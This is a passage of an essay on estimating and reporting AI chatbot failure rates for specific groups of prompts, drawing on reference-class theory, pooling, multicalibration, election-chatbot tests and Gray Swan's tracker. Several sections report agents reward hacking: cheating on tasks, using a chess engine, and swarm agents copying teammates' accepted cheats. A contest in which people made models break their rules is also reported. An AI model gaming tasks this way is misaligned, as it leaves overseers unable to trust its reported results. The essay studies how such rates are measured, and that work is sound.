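If the evaluator knew both true rates exactly, there would be a good argument for using the narrower one. Thorn considers someone who can't tell the members of a group apart and so has to give them all the same probability, q. If the group's true failure rate is r and the penalty for each prediction is its squared error, the average penalty is

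r(1 − r) + (q − r)².

This is lowest when q equals r, so anyone who uses the wider group's rate instead does worse unless the two rates are equal. Thorn proves a similar result for every "proper" scoring rule, meaning any rule under which people expect to score best by reporting what they believe.

The argument has limits, most of which Thorn points out. It concerns the total score over a whole group, so the narrower rate may still give a worse prediction for a particular prompt. It also doesn't cover penalties equal to the absolute difference between the prediction and the outcome, under which the best prediction for any failure rate below 50% is 0%. Most importantly here, it requires the evaluator to know the true rate. If the true rate for children's questions is 3%, a rate measured on 40 of them will typically be wrong by 2.7 percentage points, while the wider group's 2% would be wrong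 by only 1 point.

*Two Problems of Direct Inference* (Thorn, 2012) describes a rule for such cases proposed by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, which is to use the wider group if its interval lies entirely inside the narrower group's interval, and otherwise to use the narrower group. The interval from 1.6% to 2.6% lies inside the one from 1.4% to 16.5%, so the parent should use the wider group. With one more failure, making three in 40, the narrower group's interval would run from just under 2.6% to 19.9% and would no longer contain all of the wider group's interval. The parent would then use the narrower group, and the highest plausible failure rate would rise from 2.6% to 19.9%.

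### Partial pooling

Partial pooling avoids this jump by taking a weighted average of the two rates. If the small group has k failures in n tests and the wider group has a failure rate of μ, the estimate is

(k + mμ) / (n + m).

The wider group counts as m extra tests with a failure rate of μ. If m is 100 and μ is 2%, the estimate for the children's questions is (2 + 2)/(40 + 100), or 2.9%. A third failure would raise it only to 3.6%. With 20 failures in 400 tests, the measured rate would still be 5%, but the estimate would be 4.4%, because the wider rate has less effect when a group has more tests.

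The right value of m depends on how much groups like this one differ. If their true rates have a standard deviation of τ, m is μ(1−μ)/τ² − 1. A standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points makes m about 100. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, m is about 780 and the estimate falls to 2.1%. The evaluator can estimate τ from the other groups in the test, much as a mixed model estimates how much questions vary in difficulty.

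Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide a group that really is different. If the chatbot failed on four of the 40 children's questions, the measured rate would be 10%, but the pooled estimate would be only 4.3%. A developer looking for dangerous weaknesses should therefore also check the unpooled Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 4% to 23%.

Thorn has another way to estimate a narrow group's rate from a wider one. In his example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers. Bill belongs to its ten-member command unit, where the share is either 20% or 30%. Thorn counts all the possible ten-member units with one of those shares. Slightly more than half have the lower share, so the chance that Bill is a non-commissioned officer is about 25%. This method treats the unit as a random sample of the company, which is a doubtful assumption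 for a group of prompts that an evaluator singled out because they seemed risky. Partial pooling relies instead on evidence about how much such groups differ.

### The danger of searching many groups

An evaluator who reports a high failure rate in a small group of prompts should also report how many other groups they examined. Suppose 20 groups have the same true failure rate, and the evaluator tests each for an unusual rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

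When a group contains few tests, its measured failure rate can be far above its true rate by chance. If the chatbot's true failure rate is 2% in each of 20 groups of 40 tests, there is a 61% chance that at least one group will have three or more failures. That group's measured rate would then be at least 7.5%, nearly four times the true rate.

Combining features produces far more than 20 groups. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a prompt is in Spanish or mentions a child, define 59,048 groups, because each group can require, exclude or ignore each feature. With a false alarm rate of 5%, an evaluator who checked them all would expect almost 3,000 false alarms even if none of the features affected the failure rate.

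One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 groups, each comparison must have a false alarm rate of at most 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But this makes real problems harder to find. With 40 tests per group and a normal failure rate of 2%, a group would need at least five failures to count as unusual. A group with a true rate of 6%, three times the normal rate, would reach five only 9% of the time.

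Evaluators who can write more prompts can do better by using the first test to find suspicious groups and then testing those groups on new prompts. A group with a true failure rate of 2% has only about a 5% chance of producing three or more failures in a new set of 40. Evaluators can also use several hundred new prompts, since only a few groups need a second test.

### When a prompt belongs to two groups

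Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of all prompts, 4% of Spanish prompts and 10% of medical prompts, and nobody has tested it on medical prompts in Spanish. How likely is it to fail on one of those?

The philosopher John Pollock (2007) pointed out in *Probable Probabilities* that two group rates like these are consistent with any rate in the overlap, from 0% to 100%. Knowing the size of the overlap can narrow this range. If a tenth of the Spanish prompts are medical, for example, the chatbot can't fail on more than 40% of those medical prompts, because failures on 40% of them would already account for the entire 4% failure rate on Spanish prompts.

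Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion until someone has collected data on the overlap. According to Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Kyburg and Teng proposed in 2001 that the probability lies between the two group rates. That would mean between 4% and 10% for the Spanish medical prompt. But if language and subject each add their own risk of failure, the true rate will be above 10%.

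Kyburg's earlier theory was less informative. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of Fred, who smokes heavily and has high cholesterol. In the example, 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease. Kyburg's system puts Fred's risk at 15% if it has only the first figure, but anywhere between 0% and 100% if it has both, so the extra information makes the answer useless.

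### Thorn's formula

Thorn argues that the two group rates often justify a single number. Imagine 100 Spanish prompts, of which 4 fail, and 100 medical prompts, of which 10 fail. Taking one prompt from each group gives 10,000 possible pairs. Both prompts fail in 4 × 10 = 40 pairs, and both succeed in 96 × 90 = 8,640. Thorn discards the pairs with one failure and one success. Of the 8,680 that remain, both prompts fail in 40, or about 0.5%. In general, for group rates r and s, the probability is

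rs / (rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)).

A medical prompt in Spanish belongs to both groups, so it forms a pair with itself, and the two outcomes in that pair must match. By Thorn's definition, the class of matching pairs is more specific than either group, so its rate takes priority over theirs. Loui (1986) had already given the same formula in *Computing Reference Classes*, which describes how to program Kyburg's rules. Loui compared using the formula to making a kind of independence assumption.

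The formula gives sensible answers when the rates are on opposite sides of 50%. In Thorn's example, Robert lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. If 60% of the people in south-facing apartments own a car, and 40% of those on the third floor do, the formula gives a 50% chance that Robert owns one. But when both rates are below 50%, the answer is lower than either of them. Under the formula, a 10% failure rate counts as evidence that the chatbot will succeed, even if it fails on only 2% of other prompts.

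The random-worlds method of Bacchus and colleagues has the same problem. It treats every possible world that fits what a person knows as equally likely, and takes the share of those worlds in which the chatbot fails as the probability of failure. If the two groups have only one member in common and the person does not know the overall rate, the result is Thorn's formula. For Fred, the formula gives a 1.7% risk of heart disease, far below the 9% for heavy smokers, even though he also has high cholesterol.

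Thorn's choice of pairs is also questionable because he keeps or discards them according to their outcomes, which Salmon's account of reference classes forbids. Thorn also discusses a referee's point that someone could instead form groups of three, with one Spanish prompt and two medical ones, and keep those whose outcomes all match. This class is even more specific, and its failure rate is only 0.05%. Thorn can recover his original answer only by limiting the size of such groups. He has no direct argument for a limit, but argues that without one, similar constructions would undermine every inference from a group to an individual.

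### The effect of the overall failure rate

Pollock's *Joint Probabilities* combines the same group rates with the overall rate, a. The formula is

rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs).

With an overall failure rate of 2%, this gives about 18% for Spanish medical prompts. In terms of odds, 2% means one failure for every 49 successes. Spanish prompts have one failure for every 24 successes, about twice the overall odds, and medical prompts have one for every 9, about 5.4 times the overall odds. If both increases apply, the odds are about 11 times the overall odds, or one failure for every 4.4 successes.

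Thorn's and Pollock's answers differ because Thorn's formula is equivalent to Pollock's with the overall rate set to 50%. A group rate of 10% is reassuring if half of all prompts fail, but worrying if only 2% do. Pollock's answer would rise to 31% if the overall rate were 1%, and fall to 4% if the overall rate were 10%.

Pollock uses a medical example to show what goes wrong when people ignore the overall rate. A disease affects 10% of patients, and a positive result on either of two tests alone means a 40% chance of having it. His formula gives a patient with two positive results an 80% chance. With an overall rate of 50% instead, it gives about 30%, which is lower than the chance after one positive result.

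Thorn's conditions allow someone to use his formula even when they know the overall rate, because both groups are more specific than the class of all prompts. But the formula doesn't use that rate. Thorn accepts that the rate can matter, and gives an example in which half of each group has some property, two thirds of the whole population has it, and everyone belongs to at least one group. It follows that nobody in the overlap has the property. He replies that his formula is only for cases in which the overlap's rate is unknown, and here it can be worked out. This reply doesn't help with the chatbot, because the overall rate of 2% doesn't determine the overlap's rate but does show that both features are warning signs.

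A puzzle in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* shows how much the overall figures can add. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid and the rest sneaked in. Nine of the 10 boy scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, and the counts show that he paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make 11 payers, but only 10 people paid, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian. Taken alone, the rate for the whole crowd would suggest a 99% chance that Alfred sneaked in, the rate for scouts 10%, and the rate for Canadians 33%. Thorn's formula would put the chance at about 5%, and Pollock's at about 0.06%.

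Thorn also objects to Pollock's method. If an outcome occurs in 50% of each of two groups but only 1% of the whole population, Pollock's formula gives a 99% chance in their overlap, which Thorn finds peculiar. The result is less peculiar if the population is a sensible one, because being in each group then multiplies the odds by 99. But Thorn takes the population to be everything that exists, where almost any outcome is rare. With prompts, an evaluator can choose a more useful population, such as all the messages a chatbot receives. The overall rate and the group rates must both come from that population. Combining a 2% overall rate from everyday use with group rates from a difficult test would give a meaningless result.

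### When Pollock's formula is too high

Pollock's formula assumes that the two features are independent once the outcome is given. Among failed replies, medical prompts must make up the same share of Spanish prompts as of all prompts, and the same must hold among successful replies. Pollock argues that it is reasonable to expect this when there is no evidence against it. In a very large population, nearly all possible sets of groups with the given rates come very close to meeting this assumption. If we also know the overall rate, the random-worlds method gives the same formula, and the result for the chatbot is 18%.

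He tested the formula by giving 13 people five seconds to look for "box" and "cat" in each of 100 word lists. He then predicted how often a word was really absent when two people had both failed to find it. On average, the measured figure was 99.5% of the predicted one. This would be a weak test if each person's "no" was usually right, because the formula would then give nearly the same prediction even with the wrong overall rate of absence. For example, if a "no" was right 90% of the time, the formula would give 98.2% with the correct rate for "box" and 98.8% with an incorrect rate of 50%.

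Pollock warns that the independence assumption usually fails when both features cause the outcome. A disease causes positive test results, so two tests can be independent among people who have the disease. But poison and gunshots both cause death, so if someone who died had been shot, there is less reason to suspect poison as well. In such cases, Pollock treats his formula's answer as an upper limit.

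A prompt's language and subject are more like poison and gunshots, because they can cause a failure but a failure can't cause them. This suggests that the failure rate for Spanish medical prompts is below 18%. Suppose each feature lowers the chance of success by its own factor, with Spanish lowering it from 98% to 96% and a medical subject from 98% to 90%. The chance of success with both is then 98% × (96/98) × (90/98), or about 88%, so the failure rate is about 12%.

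The overlap's failure rate can exceed even 18% if the two features together cause failures that neither causes alone. A chatbot might know drug names well in English but confuse them in Spanish. This would affect hardly any other prompts in either group, so the overlap's failure rate could be much higher than either group's rate suggests.

Evaluators can usually write prompts for the overlap, and even a small test would help choose between these answers. If the chatbot fails on 18% of medical prompts in Spanish, a test of 20 such prompts has a 98% chance of producing at least one failure. If it fails on 0.5%, the chance is about 10%. Telling a failure rate of 12% from one of 18%, however, would take several hundred prompts.

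Tests that cover only part of the overlap can also be useful. Bacchus and colleagues consider Tweety, a magpie that may or may not be moody. If 90% of birds chirp but only 20% of moody magpies do, they argue, the chance that Tweety chirps should be somewhat below 90%. Similarly, a high failure rate on Spanish questions about children's medicines should raise the estimate for Spanish medical prompts in general, even though the next prompt may be about an adult.

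### Making predictions for many groups at once

A clinic that uses the chatbot every day needs failure probabilities for thousands of prompts. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that finding these is in one way easier than finding the probability for a single case. Data can show that a whole system of predictions is wrong, and can then be used to improve it, even though data can't show which of several groups gives the right probability for one person or prompt.

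Suppose the clinic has a predictor, a program that estimates from each prompt the chance that the chatbot's reply will fail. The predictor is consistent with a group of prompts if its average prediction for the group is within some tolerance, ε, of the group's actual failure rate. It is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is consistent with every group in it. The groups may overlap, and some may be defined by the predictor's own estimates, such as all prompts to which it gives a 20% chance of failure.

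Researchers can multicalibrate any predictor by repeating three steps:

1. Compare its average prediction with the measured failure rate in each group.
2. If the gap in some group is larger than ε, raise or lower every prediction in that group by the size of the gap.
3. Check all the groups again, because the change may have affected other groups that overlap with this one.

Each correction lowers the predictor's average squared error by the group's share of prompts multiplied by the square of the gap. The error can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

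For example, suppose that 20% of the clinic's prompts are in Spanish, 10% are medical and 2% are both. The predictor starts by giving every prompt a 2% chance of failure. Spanish prompts actually fail 4% of the time, so the first correction adds 2 points to the prediction for each of them. The average prediction for medical prompts is now 2.4%, because a fifth of them are in Spanish. Their actual failure rate is 10%, so the next correction adds 7.6 points to each. This makes the average for Spanish prompts too high, so the corrections continue. With a very small tolerance, the final predictions are close to those of predictor A in the table.

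| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and medical | 2% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Spanish only | 18% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Medical only | 8% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Neither | 72% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Predictor B also has the right average for Spanish prompts, medical prompts and all prompts together. Multicalibration on these three groups therefore doesn't determine the failure rate in the overlap. To choose between the predictors, the clinic has to add the overlap as a fourth group and test it.

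Roth and Tolbert describe a general procedure for resolving such disagreements. The tester takes all the prompts on which two predictors differ by more than ε and divides them by which predictor gives the higher number. At least one part contains half or more of these prompts. The predictors' averages on that part differ by more than ε, so at least one predictor is wrong by more than ε/2. The tester then tests prompts from that part, corrects whichever predictor is wrong, and repeats the process until the two rarely disagree by much. Every correction makes a predictor more accurate.

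For this procedure, the clinic needs graded replies to a random sample of its prompts, and it has to be able to tell which groups a prompt belongs to before the chatbot replies. Small groups require a larger overall sample, because few of their prompts will appear in it. Adding more groups increases the required sample by less. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, about 4,600 tests are enough for 95% confidence that one group's measured rate is within 2 points of the true one. To have 95% confidence that the rates for 1,000 groups are all that close, about 13,200 tests in each group are enough, and the same prompt can count toward many groups.

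Rare failures take more examples to predict well. Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 34,000 examples could be enough to make two fairly accurate predictors agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases. But a predictor that always outputs 0% is already within 5 points of a true rate of 2%. The predictors could also still disagree about every medical prompt in Spanish, because those prompts are only 2% of the total. With a tolerance of half a point and an average failure rate of 2%, the same formula gives nearly 50 million examples. This is a worst-case figure, and a clinic that cares about a few known groups would need far fewer. The clinic would also have to repeat the checks as its patients' questions change, because a predictor can have the right average for a group and still be wrong about parts of it that later become more common.

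## What an evaluation report should state about its prompts

Most people who rely on a failure rate did not run the test. The manager of a clinic may read that a chatbot fails on 2% of health questions and wonder whether this holds for the clinic's patients, many of whom write in Spanish. The manager needs the rate for the most specific group of prompts that resembles the patients' questions, or enough detail to calculate it. OpenAI warns that its difficult prompts do not represent ordinary traffic, which discourages readers from misusing a rate but doesn't give them a better one.

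### A rule for reporting group rates

Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity rules out applying a broad rate to a case when we know that the case belongs to a narrower class with a different rate. Readers of an evaluation report can't check whether its failure rate meets this requirement, because they don't know what the evaluator knows. Evaluators could solve this problem by also reporting the failure rate for any group of prompts whose rate they know to be materially different from the one they report. This rule is an inference from Hempel, who was writing about scientific explanation.

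In the earlier example of dose questions, the evaluator would have to publish the overall rate of 6% and the 12% rate for Spanish questions, but not the rate for Spanish questions sent on a Tuesday, which is also close to 12%.

"Materially" needs a definition, and a fixed gap in percentage points works badly for rare failures. Rates of 0.01% and 0.1% are less than a tenth of a point apart, but a school that expects 100,000 messages a year would see 10 failures at the first rate and 100 at the second. Evaluators could instead report any group whose rate is more than double or less than half the overall rate, or falls on the other side of a limit that matters to readers. They also need evidence that the gap is more than chance. If a group is too small to provide that evidence, they can still report the counts, such as "2 failures in 40", so that readers can see both the possible problem and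 how uncertain it is.

The rule covers only what evaluators know, so an evaluator could satisfy it by never sorting the results by language. Evaluators should list the prompt features they checked, including those that made no difference, and the obvious ones they did not record. A parent who asks a model about a child's medicine could then see from the report that nobody had recorded whether the test questions concerned children or adults.

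### Eight things to state

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Target population | They have to compare it with their own prompts. |
| Source and selection of prompts | Prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them give higher rates than a random sample. |
| Group shares, in the test and in the population | Readers with a different mix can reweight the results. |
| Group rates, with counts | Readers can use the closest group and judge how precise its rate is. |
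| Exclusions | Leaving out timeouts or refusals may remove the hardest prompts. |
| Access route and safeguards | A model may answer differently in an app and through a developer interface. |
| Dates and model version | Both the product and people's questions change. |
| Effect of other mixes | A different mix may change the ranking or push a model over a limit. |

The sentence "the model fails 2% of the time" includes none of these. A complete version, for an invented group of clinics, might read:

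> Version 3.1 of the model fails on an estimated 2.0% of the health questions that patients typed on the clinics' website in September 2026 (95% interval: 1.3% to 2.7%). A failure is a reply in which a nurse finds a wrong dose or missing safety advice. The evaluators drew 1,000 English and 1,000 Spanish questions at random and sent each one once, between October 5 and 9, through the website with its usual safeguards. The model failed on 15 of the English questions (1.5%) and 65 of the Spanish ones (6.5%). Of the questions patients typed, 90% are in English and 10% in Spanish. The evaluators counted timeouts as failures and left out questions with photographs, which are 5% of all questions. They did not record patients' ages. The overall rate stays below the clinics' 3% limit as long as Spanish questions are less than 30% of the mix.

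A patient who writes in Spanish can now use a failure rate of 6.5% instead of 2%. Another group of clinics, where 40% of the questions are in Spanish, can estimate its own rate at about 3.5%, which is over the limit, assuming its patients ask similar questions in each language. Nobody can use the report to approve the model for questions with photographs. If the model failed on all of them, its failure rate across all questions would be 6.9%.

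A report should state when its prompts were collected, because the mix of topics can change quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in mid-October, reported that about 0.51% of US conversations in the Claude app were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported a share of more than 5% on Election Day. If a chatbot failed on 14% of election questions and 1% of everything else, its overall failure rate would rise from about 1.1% to 1.7% between those dates. The share of its failures that came from election questions would rise from 7% to 42%.

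Evaluators can state in one sentence whether safeguards were active. In the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute explains that it disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect performance in public use.

### The election test of seven chatbots

Before the 2026 midterms, the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline, according to interim results that Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) published under the title *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

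The announcement clearly identifies the source of its questions, which were popular Google autocomplete suggestions used word for word. The questions covered 63 races for the House, the Senate and state governorships that forecasters rated as close in July. A companion post, *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), gives the collection dates as July 24 to October 20.

According to the announcement, about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven services answered equal numbers of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. The overall rate of 13.9% would therefore have been a poor guide for users of most of these services.

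But the announcement does not give the number of answers behind each rate. If Claude's rate came from 30 answers, the 95% interval would run from about 19% to 51%. With 300 answers, it would run from about 28% to 39%. The announcement also does not state who or what graded the answers. The nonprofit promised a full account of its methods in its final report.

The target population is narrower than "election questions" suggests. Autocomplete suggestions reflect what people type into a search engine, which may differ from what they ask a chatbot. The 63 races also included no judicial contests or ballot measures. Anthropic found that people asked Claude for help choosing how to vote much more often in these lower-profile contests, so voters may depend most on a chatbot's answer in contests this test did not cover.

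A report that compares languages should state whether it calculated the rate of wrong answers from all the questions or only from those that the chatbots answered. For Spanish voting questions, 32% of the results were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. If 10 of every 100 questions in each language got a wrong answer, the rate would be 10% in both languages when counting all the questions, but 15% in Spanish and 12% in English when counting only those that the chatbots answered.

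The access route led to a public dispute. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that part of the test had used Anthropic's developer interface. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive, while the nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web interface. Election testers who had used developer interfaces for five models had already written in the Las Vegas Sun in 2024 that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the chatbots' web pages.

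Publishing the failure rate and number of answers for each interface would help settle such a dispute. If the true rates were 33% through the developer interface and 20% on the web, about 170 questions through each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both rates would be useful, because a company building a voting guide on the developer interface needs a different rate from a voter using the app. The report should also state when the testing was done. On October 17, EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported that Claude would begin answering questions about polling places and identification later that month, so a rate from early October might not describe the product that people used in November.

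A low average can also hide a group's higher rate. The companion post reports that 869 of the 151,872 answers, or 0.6%, quoted polls from Wedgewood, a firm that had admitted inventing data. All 869 concerned 15 of the 63 races. If the answers were evenly spread across races, the rate in those 15 was about 2.4%, and it was presumably higher for questions about who was winning. The nonprofit listed the affected races, as the reporting rule would require.

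Other election tests produced different figures. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study of four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. In the seven-chatbot test, 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. These tests differed in their questions, chatbots or definitions of failure, so a voter can't tell from the headline figures which one applies.

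### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, is a public record of safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. Gray Swan defines the reward hacking rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

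This definition is precise, but readers can easily lose track of it. Faisal (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of scenarios, which would be a fifth of one scenario. Astra cheated in at least one scenario, but the exact number can't be worked out from the 0.8%.

Very different patterns can produce the same average over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could mean that it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, a company whose work resembled those two scenarios should expect constant cheating, while most other companies should expect none. Gray Swan describes the scenarios as ordinary tasks and weights them equally, but an office that does one kind of task all day needs the rate for that scenario.

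The tracker's front page gives neither the scenario rates nor the number of runs. Faisal adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs, and every model's rate would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate was 1.1%, so some scenarios probably had several variants. The number of runs matters for close comparisons because, in a scenario with only five runs, one instance of cheating would add 0.8 points to a model's average, more than the gap between Astra and Sol.

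The unit of counting can matter even more. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, people tried to make models break their rules. Each message counted as one attempt, and 2.8% of the 5.7 million attempts succeeded. But participants could keep trying, and 26% of them (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once.

Readers also need the definition of cheating, because a small change in the instructions can change the result completely. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that a chess game would test "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a file defining "your ability" as the model's own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five attempts. The samples are small, but chance could not plausibly explain the difference. Hoang argued that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its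 ability, so the original result may reflect unclear instructions as well as dishonesty.

In its study of cheating, the AI Security Institute defined cheating as an action that goes outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly prohibit. It also described its automated grader, checked it against cases that people identified, and called its cheating rates lower bounds because the grader might miss some cases.

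A report should also state whether the agents worked alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A company that runs agents in teams should not rely on a failure rate measured on agents working alone.

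Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating on minor tasks is a sign of worse trouble when the stakes are higher. That may be true, but high-stakes tasks are a different population of prompts, so the evidence would have to come from comparing the same models on both kinds of task.

Gray Swan meets several of the requirements. It publishes every result, dates its charts, logs its changes and invites people to report errors. It sensibly describes its methods on a separate page, but journalists and buyers will mostly repeat the headline rate. Gray Swan would help them most by showing each model's worst scenario and the number of runs beside that rate.

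### What existing guidance asks for

NIST AI 800-2 is a draft voluntary guide to automated testing of language models. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. NIST presented the initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31.

The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", meaning the result for each prompt. Item-level results labelled by language, topic and so on would be even better than a table of group rates, because readers could form groups that the evaluator had not thought of. But an evaluator who follows the draft's advice can still decide not to publish them. The reporting rule is stricter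 because it requires at least the group rates that the evaluator knows to be materially different.

The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to report how much the result for each task varies between runs. They ran 14 models five times on each task, and distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails different tasks each time. In the first case, evaluators may be able to find a feature that the failed tasks share and report a separate rate for tasks that have it. The comment also recommends reporting the severity of failures, because a simple failure rate gives a badly formatted reply the same weight as a deleted database. It gives much less guidance on which tasks a test should contain.

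A test result can serve as evidence in a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. For the invented clinics, the claim might be that the model fails on less than 3% of patients' questions, and the evidence would be the test. The argument would have to show that the test questions resemble the patients' questions, which is impossible without the details in the table above. Lee and colleagues also point out that a developer may update a model without the system owner's control. The clinics would then need evidence that the old rate still applied.

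Some readers will find no published group that matches their prompts. A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), offers organizations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. A clinic whose patients send photographs could use this method to test the questions that the invented report left out.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

Developers who know what is in a test may train their models to pass it. Evaluators can reduce this risk by describing the groups of prompts without publishing the prompts themselves. Gray Swan, for example, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. A developer who learns that a tenth of a test consists of questions in Spanish about doses may still train its model on such questions, but patients benefit if the model also gets better at new ones. When prompts are private, readers can't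 check whether the labels and grades are right, so an independent auditor may need to see the prompts. For dangerous subjects, evaluators may also have to use broad groups, because a precise description of where a model fails could help an attacker.

Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold conversations than to withhold rates. Anthropic's October analysis of 250,000 conversations reported how often requests broke its election rules without publishing what anyone wrote. Some of the shares it gave were as small as 0.002%, which would be about five conversations. A rate for a very small group can still expose someone. If only one patient at a clinic asks about a rare disease, a failure rate for that group reveals how the chatbot answered that patient. Evaluators can merge such groups with larger ones and say so in the report.

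The rule covers only groups whose rates differ materially, so it does not require a report to list hundreds of group rates, which would make it hard to read. The complete statement for the clinics took one paragraph. Longer details can go in a methods section or a data file. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) has separate sections on its prompts, grading and limitations before its findings.

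The hardest objection to answer is that developers could choose favorable groups after seeing the results. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 5% in each of 20 groups, with 100 tests per group. There is a 53% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 1% or less, and a developer could advertise that group's rate. Naming the groups before the test limits such selection. Vaid registered all 17 experiments in advance, so this is feasible even for large studies.

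If evaluators find an unexpectedly high failure rate in a group they did not name in advance, they should still publish it, with the precautions against false alarms described earlier. An unexpectedly low rate needs the same precautions before anyone uses it to promote the model.

A developer could still name only the groups of prompts on which it expects its model to do well. Regulators or large customers can prevent this by specifying some of the groups themselves. A health service, for instance, could require separate failure rates for each language its patients use and for questions about children.
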